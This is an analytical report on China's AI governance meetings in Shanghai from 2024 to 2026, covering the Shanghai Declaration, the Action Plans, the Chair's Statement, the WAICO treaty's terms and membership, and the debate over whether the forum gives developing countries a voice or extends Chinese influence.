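# China's High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance at the World AI Conference

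## What the meeting is and how it grew from 2024 to 2026

The High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance is a yearly gathering of government officials and heads of international organisations that China has hosted in Shanghai since 2024. It takes place during the World AI Conference (WAIC), a trade fair and conference on artificial intelligence, and the two share an official title and opening ceremony. At each meeting, China has issued a document on how countries should develop and govern AI: the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance in 2024, the Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025, and a Chair's Statement in 2026. The 2026 event was also the setting for a treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

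### The trade fair and the Initiative

WAIC is older than the High-Level Meeting. China's government launched it in 2018, according to the United Nations' development agency, UNDP (2026), and had held it six times when China's State Council (2024) announced the new format. Companies exhibit models, chips and robots there. Researchers and executives speak at forums, and buyers look for suppliers.

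The hosts are Chinese official bodies. UNIDO (2024), the UN's industrial development agency, lists the 2024 hosts as the foreign ministry, the state planning commission, the ministries of education, of science and technology, and of industry, the internet regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the Shanghai city government. The 2025 list, in the Chinese news report *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (Huanqiu, 2025), also includes the commission that oversees state-owned companies. Neither list includes a foreign government or international organisation.

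The diplomatic side goes back to October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's UN ambassador then sent the text to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, resembles AI principles published elsewhere: AI should serve people, remain under human control, be tested according to its level of risk, protect privacy and avoid discrimination. In more pointed passages, China asked suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It wanted all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and it opposed "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral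 coercive measures" (China's usual phrase for sanctions and export controls, such as the American limits on advanced chips). It also asked for a greater voice for developing countries and supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. Most of this reappears, sometimes word for word, in the documents from Shanghai.

China organized its work on the Initiative around the existing World AI Conference instead of building a new summit. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, said much the same in the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), where he said China had carried out the Initiative and built a platform for international exchange "on the basis of the World AI Conference."

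### July 2024: Li Qiang and the Shanghai Declaration

Li Qiang, China's premier and head of government, opened the first joint event on 4 July 2024. The timing helped him. Three days earlier the UN General Assembly had unanimously adopted a Chinese-proposed resolution on AI capacity building, with more than 140 co-sponsors, as China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) reported. ("Capacity building" is the diplomatic term for help with training, computing power, data and institutions, so that a country can use and govern AI itself.)

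*Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises Li's three suggestions. He said countries should cooperate on innovation, including on cross-border data flows, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains. They should help developing countries catch up and make AI services affordable for small firms and ordinary people. They should also coordinate their rules and technical standards through an international mechanism open to everyone. China had its own interest in free trade in equipment because it could not freely buy the best AI chips.

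The foreign guests the ministry named were Luís Roberto Barroso, president of Brazil's Supreme Court; Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries set up; and Gerd Müller, the head of UNIDO. None was a head of government. According to the plan in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), the diplomatic meeting was a forum within the conference, where a science ministry official would chair and delegates would present their policies in turn. The main document was the Shanghai Declaration, a short text on AI development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being.

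### July 2025: Li Qiang and the Action Plan

Li returned to open the second event, which ran from 26 to 28 July 2025. He argued that the rules for AI were fragmented and that countries needed to agree on a common framework soon. This time he proposed an institution to address the fragmentation, a world AI cooperation organisation, which became WAICO a year later. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025) reports that he described made-up answers from AI systems, deepfakes and "AI proliferation" as risks that worried the public. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), he also said that AI had to remain a tool that humans control, however the technology changed.

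The High-Level Meeting took place that same afternoon. Yin Hejun, the science minister, chaired it, and delegates discussed innovation, the gap between rich and poor countries, and joint governance, according to *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025) by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. WIPO sent its deputy head, Wang Binying. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for AI, were also in Shanghai for the event. Bouverot called for a "strong, inclusive global governance framework", according to Cao's *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance* (2025). Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, argued in an onstage conversation that China and the United States should discuss whether AI should be allowed to control weapons or copy itself.

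Besides the 13-point Action Plan, the hosts launched several smaller projects at the opening ceremony. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists an open-source AI initiative, a collection of cases in which other countries used Chinese AI, a new governance centre, and MAZU, a warning system for severe weather and other hazards.

### July 2026: Xi Jinping, the Chair's Statement and a treaty

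Xi opened the conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended it, according to the German broadcaster DW. Foreign heads of state and government, who had been missing in 2024, also spoke: President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia and Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke too. In China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), Chen Jie, a vice-mayor of Shanghai, called the event China's "first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector". The description is odd for the third meeting in a series, but it fits the change in the guests' rank.

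In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) argued that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that the world needed a "just and equitable" system for governing it. First, he called for openness, including open-source AI. Second, he said countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about restrictions on Chinese technology. His third point concerned cultural diversity. Fourth, he backed the UN's role and called for capacity building in the Global South (developing countries).

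China then promised that over five years it would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up application centres with six groupings of states (including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), and enable 30 countries to use MAZU. The official accounts of Li's two speeches contain no numerical commitments like these.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) that the visiting speakers "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi." This is partly true of Guterres, who praised Xi's Initiative in *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence* and described WAICO as its natural development. But he also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries, or a handful of companies", and that the table where every nation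 needs a seat was the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had first met in Geneva that month.

The High-Level Meeting followed on 18 July. Alexander De Croo, the head of UNDP, told delegates that most countries were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it. The 15-point Chair's Statement came out during the conference, along with two further action plans, one on cooperation and one on ethics. The ethics plan was released under the guidance of China's industry ministry and other parties, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

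### What the attendance figures count

The fair and the meeting share a name, so their figures are reported together, but the largest ones are for the fair. More than 300,000 people had visited by the afternoon of 6 July 2024, and organisers expected purchases of 15 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024). In 2026 the fair had more than 400,000 visitors and 1,117 exhibiting companies, and organisers estimated intended purchases at 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion). These figures indicate commercial interest in Chinese AI but don't measure how many governments support China's ideas about governing it.

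The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) is the most useful account of the diplomacy because it distinguishes between the conference, the High-Level Meeting and the treaty. The report on the 2026 meeting by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), gives the same figure of about 80.

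| Year | What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People at the opening ceremony | About 1,000 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 2024 | Prominent guests at the whole event | More than 1,300, from over 50 countries | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| 2025 | People at the opening ceremony | More than 1,000 | Xinhua |
| 2025 | Participants in the whole conference | More than 1,200, from over 40 countries and regions | WIPO |
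| 2025 | Countries and international organisations at the High-Level Meeting | More than 40 | WIPO |
| 2026 | Countries and international organisations at the High-Level Meeting | About 80 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 2026 | Countries and international organisations with officials at the whole conference | 102 | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| 2026 | Countries that signed the WAICO treaty | 29 | Shanghai Municipal Government |

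Of the figures for countries and organisations, only the two for the High-Level Meeting count the same thing in different years, and they suggest that participation roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. Both combine countries and organisations, so neither gives the number of governments that attended. The figure of 102 is also a combined total, not a number of countries. The 2025 numbers are also imprecise. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reports that the 1,200 guests came from "upwards of 30" countries and regions, while WIPO puts the number at over 40.

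### What standing the documents have

A declaration is a statement of political intent. It creates no legal duties, and its weight comes from whoever has agreed to it. It is hard to establish who agreed to the Shanghai Declaration. Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) uses the first person plural throughout ("we agree", "we resolve"), but nobody has defined the "we". China Daily wrote that the event "adopted" the Declaration, while the foreign ministry wrote that the conference "issued" it. Xinhua Silk Road, a Chinese state news service, reported that attendees had "widely endorsed" China's proposal for AI governance, without saying which attendees. The Declaration's last paragraph includes the line "We look forward to positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not already agreed to it.

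China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) lists steps for "all parties" to take, but it isn't binding either and sets no deadlines or budget. Chinese officials described its origin in two ways. Speaking to delegates on the day of its release, Ma (2025) thanked "all countries for their contributions to its adoption" in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. Three days later, the spokesman Guo Jiakun presented it as "China's wisdom and contribution" in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025).

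The 2024 and 2025 texts were published without a list of endorsing states, and the accounts by the foreign ministry, UNIDO and WIPO do not include one either. By contrast, the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain names 28 countries and the European Union. A delegation's attendance in Shanghai does not show that its government endorsed either text, so it would be a mistake to describe either one as an agreement among the states that attended. Some governments may well have agreed to the texts in private or helped to draft them.

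The 2026 Chair's Statement mostly avoids this difficulty, because a chair's statement is the host's own summary and needs nobody else's consent. Hosts often choose this form when they cannot get a negotiated text or do not want to spend months on one. China has not said which reason applied here. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) still uses collective phrases such as "the Conference recognized", and again names no endorsing states.

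The treaty differs from the other three kinds of document because a treaty can create legal obligations, though only for states that consent to be bound by it. Representatives of 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Signing a treaty is usually a first step, followed by ratification at home. The treaty is also the only one of the four kinds of document for which China has said how many states took part.

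## The case that the meeting gives developing countries a voice

Chinese officials and scholars defend the High-Level Meeting mainly as a response to exclusion. They say a few rich states and large companies were writing the rules for AI, while most countries had little say in them and little access to the technology. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) argues this at the greatest length. Yao leads a team at a Fudan University centre that the hosts launched during the 2025 conference, so this is the hosts' own view rather than an outside assessment.

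The argument is that a handful of countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and leading models, and also set the technical standards. Developing countries have weak infrastructure, high costs of access, AI that handles their languages badly, and limited means of regulating it. If nothing changes, Yao argued, they will go on supplying data, buying finished products and following other people's rules. Rivalry between the great powers makes this worse, because export controls and technology alliances narrow the choices of smaller states. On this view, countries should make the rules at the UN, where every state has a seat, and capacity building should be a central part of AI governance, because a government that can't run or test the systems under discussion can do little with its seat.

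Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said in July 2024 that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024).

Many governments that are not close to China also accept that the gap is widening. The UN General Assembly noted it "with concern" in a consensus resolution. The claim about who writes the rules needs more qualification, because the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Park declaration, though a small share of the UN's 193 members, include India, Kenya and Nigeria, as well as China.

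### What the Declaration and the Action Plan propose

The first and longest of the Shanghai Declaration's five sections covers AI development. It calls for AI in hospitals, schools, farms, factories and mines, more technology transfer, and "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" for all countries. It also repeats the Initiative's demand that suppliers obey local laws, and asks for respect for religious and cultural traditions. The passage most relevant to the claim about voice is in the governance section, which supports the UN as the "main channel" and calls for "increasing the representation and voice of developing countries".

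The 2025 Action Plan has 13 points. Most concern development: innovation, industrial uses, infrastructure, open source, data, energy, standards and the use of AI in public services. One covers safety, and the last three cover the UN, capacity building, and cooperation among companies, researchers and governments. The plan goes well beyond the 2024 text on several subjects.

| Subject | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | 2025 Action Plan |
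|---|---|---|
| Open source | No mention, only a general "spirit of openness" | Cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation, compliance rules and safety guidelines |
| Data | Free and orderly flow within the law; jointly built datasets | The same, plus a possible global platform for sharing data and more diverse training data |
| Infrastructure | "Fair distribution of AI infrastructure" | Clean power, networks, computing power and data centres, with help for the Global South and a unified standard for computing power |
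| Standards | Sharing of standards; ethical guidelines with broad consensus | Work through three named international standards bodies |
| Energy | AI as a tool for managing energy | Efficiency standards for AI's own use of energy and water; low-power chips |
| United Nations | The "main channel" for governance | The same, plus support for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue |

The largest addition is on capacity building. The Declaration doesn't use the term or mention China's resolution on the subject, which the General Assembly had adopted three days earlier. The Action Plan devotes a whole point to capacity building. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure with developing countries, establish joint laboratories, run training programmes, organise events that match suppliers with buyers, and create datasets together. It also proposes platforms through which countries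 would recognise each other's safety assessments, which could spare a small country from repeating expensive tests.

The Declaration and the Action Plan name very few parties and commit no money. The only organisation the Declaration names is the UN. The Action Plan names the two new UN bodies and three standards bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission). It describes them as deserving support but assigns them no tasks. The phrase "leading countries in AI" presumably covers at least China and the United States, but each government can decide for itself whether it belongs. The only year attached to a goal is in the title of the UN's 2030 Agenda, a set of development goals that members adopted in 2015.

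Like most international declarations, the Shanghai texts come without a budget, which limits what a poor country can do with them. By comparison, Brazil's national AI plan, which Yao cites as an example of a developing country building its own capacity, has a budget of 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years.

The 2026 Chair's Statement added a trade agenda. China wanted governments to consider international economic and trade rules for AI and to help developing countries take a larger part in the global division of labour. The Statement was more cautious about open source than the Action Plan, which had called a year earlier for "open sharing of basic resources". The Statement encouraged open-source development "in a responsible manner" and added that governments should respect "the independent choices of enterprises". That wording leaves room for a Chinese company to keep its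 best model closed, which could affect developing countries that rely on free Chinese models.

### The resolution and the group of friends

China's most concrete success at the UN came before the Shanghai meetings had produced anything. On 1 July 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on AI capacity building, which China had introduced, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). New Atlas reported that the United States co-sponsored it.

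In *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UN General Assembly resolved to narrow the gaps in AI between and within countries. It encouraged governments, especially those of developed countries, to offer training, share knowledge, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". It called on UN agencies to help within their existing mandates and resources. It asked the Secretary-General to report at the Assembly's 80th session, which opened in September 2025, on the particular difficulties developing countries face, with recommendations. The resolution does not cover military AI.

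The resolution creates no fund or new body, and cooperation under it is voluntary, which probably helps explain why almost nobody objected. Its most pointed phrase, a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", seems to be partly a Chinese complaint about American limits on chip exports. The United States could accept the phrase because it does not oblige anyone to lift any particular restriction.

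Three days later, Dai Bing, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, presented the resolution at a briefing during the first High-Level Meeting in Shanghai. He called it "a milestone in global AI governance", New Atlas reported. That description is generous, since the text provided no new money, but the resolution did put capacity building on the UN's agenda in terms that rich and poor countries had both accepted. Developing countries took an interest, and the South Centre (2024), a policy organisation they run, published a paper on the resolution in August.

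China then looked for partners to keep attention on AI capacity building. It hosted a high-level UN meeting on the subject with Zambia. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* lists the meeting's aims as helping governments understand AI, narrowing the gaps and sharing the benefits. The two countries also formed a Group of Friends on the subject, the UN's term for an informal circle of states that coordinate their positions and hold events. The group has no budget of its own and cannot take decisions for the UN. It helps China because Zambia's partnership makes capacity building look less like a purely Chinese project, and it gives Zambia a leading role on a subject where it would otherwise have little influence.

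### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Two other UN bodies have a stronger claim to give every country a voice. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024, and the General Assembly created them in 2025. The Action Plan, published shortly before the Assembly acted, supported their "establishment and early operation". China repeated its support in the 2026 Chair's Statement.

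The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence but makes no rules. It has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, and its co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. On 1 July 2026 it released a preliminary report on seven subjects, including the progress of AI science, jobs, security, human rights and the safety of children, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

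For a small country, the panel could be a low-cost substitute for expertise it doesn't have at home. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this depends on balancing governments' need for assessments that take political realities into account with scientists' need for freedom from political pressure. He argued that institutions lose their authority when they fail to keep that balance.

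The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart. Governments meet there to compare policies and look for common ground, and companies, academics and civil society groups also take part. The first session opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and lasted two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). It did not settle much, and in their September summary the co-chairs noted that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

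*Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes where the two bodies stood in November. The panel had begun to publish short thematic briefs and must present its findings at every Dialogue. The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. They have a harder job than their predecessors because they must also hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

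China clearly deserves credit for the capacity-building resolution, which it sponsored, but the panel and the Dialogue came from an agreement among all UN members, and China was one supporter of many. The comparison with the UN also weakens the claim that the Shanghai meeting gives developing countries a voice. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with around 50,000 people, will help to run the next UN Dialogue, while China hosts and chairs the Shanghai meeting and issues its documents. Developing countries can be heard in Shanghai and see their concerns high on the agenda, but they have no formal share in deciding what the documents contain.

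### What China has promised and carried out

The 5,000 training places that Xi offered in July 2026 are the easiest promise to measure. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) gives a period of five years, which averages 1,000 places a year. If China divided them equally among the 134 countries in Oweke's old negotiating bloc, each would get about 37 in total, or seven or eight a year. That could make a real difference to a ministry with no AI specialists, but it would not do much for a country's workforce.

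The pledge is less than five months old, so China's earlier record is a better guide to whether it will deliver. China had hosted several workshops on AI capacity building since the UN resolution and started more in 2026, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led organisation. According to Yao, the third workshop, which opened in Shanghai in October 2025, brought together 38 people from 21 countries, many of them officials, for sessions on governance, ethics, industry and education, and visits to companies and research institutes. At that size, China would need about 26 workshops a year to fill 1,000 places. It may well use larger or shorter courses, in which case the number of places will be a poor measure of how much participants learned.

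The MAZU warning system has gone further. Yao reports that by April 2026, nine months after the launch, it was operating in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands. More than 40 countries had support for using it via the cloud, and 153 countries and regions received data products. Xi's promise to help 30 countries use MAZU is hard to judge against these figures because Xinhua's report of the pledge does not specify what kind of use he meant. If he meant full installations like the first seven, China has promised to expand the programme about fourfold. If cloud access counts, China had passed 30 countries before Xi spoke. The figures also do not show whether the system has achieved its purpose of warning people earlier and saving lives.

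Xi promised six application centres. A forum of China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic bloc, had already released a plan for one of them, according to Yao.

The most persuasive examples in Yao's account come from open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. In these examples, people outside the leading AI countries built their own models for languages that large companies had served poorly. A team in Uganda used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to build Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages. Singapore's national AI programme switched from Meta's Llama to Qwen for its model of Southeast Asian languages. Laos released a national model, LaoAI, in September 2025 through a joint centre with China.

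But Alibaba had commercial reasons to release Qwen and would probably have done so without any meeting in Shanghai. The same goes for much else on Yao's list, such as Tencent's and Alibaba's data centres in the Gulf. Some entries are agreements rather than results. Huawei has agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, four times Xi's figure, but Yao does not report how many have finished. In Colombia, by contrast, Chinese institutions supported AI training, and the first group had 125 teachers.

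Yao also argues that cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, access to platforms and "short-term training", and should leave partner countries able to develop AI on their own. By that standard, Sunflower does well because Ugandans can keep working on it. A seminar or a contract for Chinese cloud services counts for much less. Yao concedes that it will take time to see whether some of the platforms and projects work.

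### The two action plans of 2026

China issued two further plans at the 2026 event. One was the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, issued by the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body) and other government departments, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). Its eight parts cover data, computing power, open source, applications, talent, standards, safety and ethics.

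Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, published the plan's full text, which is about as short as the Declaration and more specific in places. It proposes secure channels for moving data across borders in selected fields, shared collections of text in many languages, and common systems for certifying AI skills. It also proposes affordable computing services for developing countries. This is potentially the most valuable offer in any of the documents, because a country can download a model for free but still needs expensive chips to run it. The plan doesn't specify a quantity, price, provider or starting date.

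The International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan covers ethics throughout an AI system's life, the sorting of risks into categories and levels, and support from industry and society. As in the other texts, countries are to act "in light of their national conditions". The plan differs from those texts in its follow-up. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology will work with international organisations to carry it out, with a focus on developing countries, Xinhua reported. The text of the cooperation plan does not assign any institution to carry that plan out.

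### Broad texts and the treaty that followed

It is fair to object that none of these documents obliges anyone to act. Their verbs are mostly "promote", "encourage" and "explore". A government could endorse them in full without changing anything, and a developing country that received no training, computing power or data would have no grounds for complaint. Texts this broad are also easy to agree with, so wide support for them is weak evidence of support for any particular policy. The same objection applies to the UN resolution, which is entirely voluntary.

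Defenders of the meeting can reply that non-binding texts often lead to binding ones. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 advocated an AI governance mechanism "of a global scope". Li Qiang proposed WAICO a year later, and governments signed its founding treaty a year after that, which is fast for an international organisation. A first text that demanded binding commitments might have attracted fewer governments and produced no further agreement.

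The events did happen in that order, but the Declaration and the Action Plan may have contributed less to the new organisation than the reply suggests. The Action Plan's 13 points do not mention it. Li raised it in his speech that day, and China then pursued it through separate diplomacy. The fact that the treaty came later also did not in itself make the Action Plan's proposals on data, energy or open source binding. The purpose clearly carried over, since the 2026 Chair's Statement says WAICO aims to bridge the AI divide by supporting countries of the Global South. Whether a member can claim any of that support as a right depends on the terms of the treaty.

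## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the dispute over Chinese influence

The treaty sets out WAICO's purposes and creates a council to pursue them, but it does not seem to entitle members to any set amount of training, money or computing power. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, went through the text article by article and mentions no such entitlement. Members get a vote in the council, which will decide these things later. Because China proposed the organisation and hosts it, people disagree about how much influence that vote gives them.

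### From a proposal to a treaty

Li Qiang left most of the organisation's design open when he proposed it in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, the deputy foreign minister, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

That November, Xi promoted the idea at the leaders' summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in Gyeongju, South Korea. He said the organisation would set rules and help make AI a "public good". These were his first public comments on it, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025). Donald Trump had met Xi just before the summit but did not attend it.

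Basu (2026) wrote in May, in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, that developing countries had not backed the new institution, even though many used Chinese AI products and sent people to Chinese seminars. In June, Chinese officials said they were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and António Guterres watched the ceremony, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

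The next day, state media announced the organization's creation in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This was legally premature, because the treaty enters into force only after three countries have ratified it, and none had. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, at the same session that passed a new anti-corruption law (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Yicai reported. The treaty still needed two more ratifications. Even so, China had moved quickly. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which was concluded in September 2024.

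China chaired the next APEC summit, in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, and could have used it to recruit members for WAICO. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), a feature for Chinese state media published two days before the summit opened, called WAICO "a public good for improving global AI governance". But Xinhua's long report on the summit, *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* (2026), does not mention WAICO. Xi encouraged the broad use of AI and promised new institutions for cooperation on digital technology and cross-border data. APEC leaders adopt their declaration by consensus, and only six of the 21 members are known to have joined WAICO, so Xi may have decided that promoting it there would only draw attention to the disagreement.

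### What the agreement provides

WAICO's purposes are to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap in access to AI, and deal with the risks collectively. It covers only civilian AI.

The treaty lists more specific functions. WAICO would run a platform to match members that need AI products and services with members that supply them. It would help with capacity building, encourage joint research and open source, and work with the UN and other organisations. It would also "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. This last function matters most for the dispute over influence, because if 38 countries align their standards, most of them will have to change something, and Magliveras mentions no rule about whose standards should prevail.

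There are two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its own chair, with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can also admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. (SESEC is a European project that follows standards policy in China.)

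The Council needs two-thirds of all members present before it can decide anything, and it has to try for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can carry a decision. The minimum numbers work out as follows, if everyone present casts a vote:

| Members that have ratified | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed at the smallest valid meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
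| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives lower figures: 13 votes for an organisation of 29 members and one vote for an organisation of three. These hold only if one of the members present abstains and, as is usual, abstentions don't count as votes. His underlying worry is reasonable either way, because WAICO could start work with three members and two of them could run it.

Nothing in his account indicates that China has a veto or extra votes. If all 38 members voted, China would need 12 others to vote with it to block a decision.

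Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes plus one for the least developed. WAICO can also earn money from projects. It can accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could presumably pay for a course that teaches officials to use its products, and the Council would have to decide whether that distorted those purposes.

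The treaty leaves many details undecided, including the size of members' contributions and the chair's powers. WAICO was also still settling its leadership after the signing, according to SESEC. The Council will settle many of these matters through its rules of procedure and financial regulations. This gives early ratifiers an advantage, since they could adopt the rules before most signatories have a vote. A member that dislikes the rules can leave with a year's notice, but it still has to pay what it owes.

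### Who has joined and who has stayed out

Dominica signed on 30 July and seven other countries followed a day later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight and the original 29 make up the 37 members on SESEC's list.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC includes Russia here) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
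| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Guo did not name the 38th when he gave the new total in November.

The 37 countries on the list include no members of the G7 or the European Union. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also absent, although all three belong to BRICS with China. Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand are not on the list either, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony in Shanghai. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations came to the conference, so a fair number of governments evidently wanted to attend without joining, at least for now.

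SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and people. China alone accounts for more than a third of those people, so the figure is a weak measure of how widely WAICO appeals. The number of countries is a better measure, and 37 is about a fifth of the UN's membership. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that a Chinese official said privately that Beijing planned to expand WAICO greatly, mostly in the Global South.

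Chatham House also describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, which is wrong unless the term covers Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Some members are close partners of China or under heavy Western sanctions, but Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia deal with both China and the West.

### The case that WAICO extends Chinese influence

The critics' case could hold even if China doesn't control WAICO's votes. Suppose a health ministry sends its staff on a course in Shanghai and then finds a cheap Chinese cloud service through WAICO's matching platform. The staff learn the service's documentation and safety tests. When the government later writes rules for medical AI, it's easiest to require what the ministry already uses. Suppliers from elsewhere then have to adapt to Chinese practice, even though nobody forced the ministry to adopt it.

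Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), argued in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that norms may spread "with infrastructure and model integration rather than through documents". Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, similarly argued that institutions shape what people regard as good practice over time by training officials, bringing governments together and setting standards. He is worried because he thinks China's idea of sovereignty over technology amounts to deference to state control of information, without the limits that human rights law would set.

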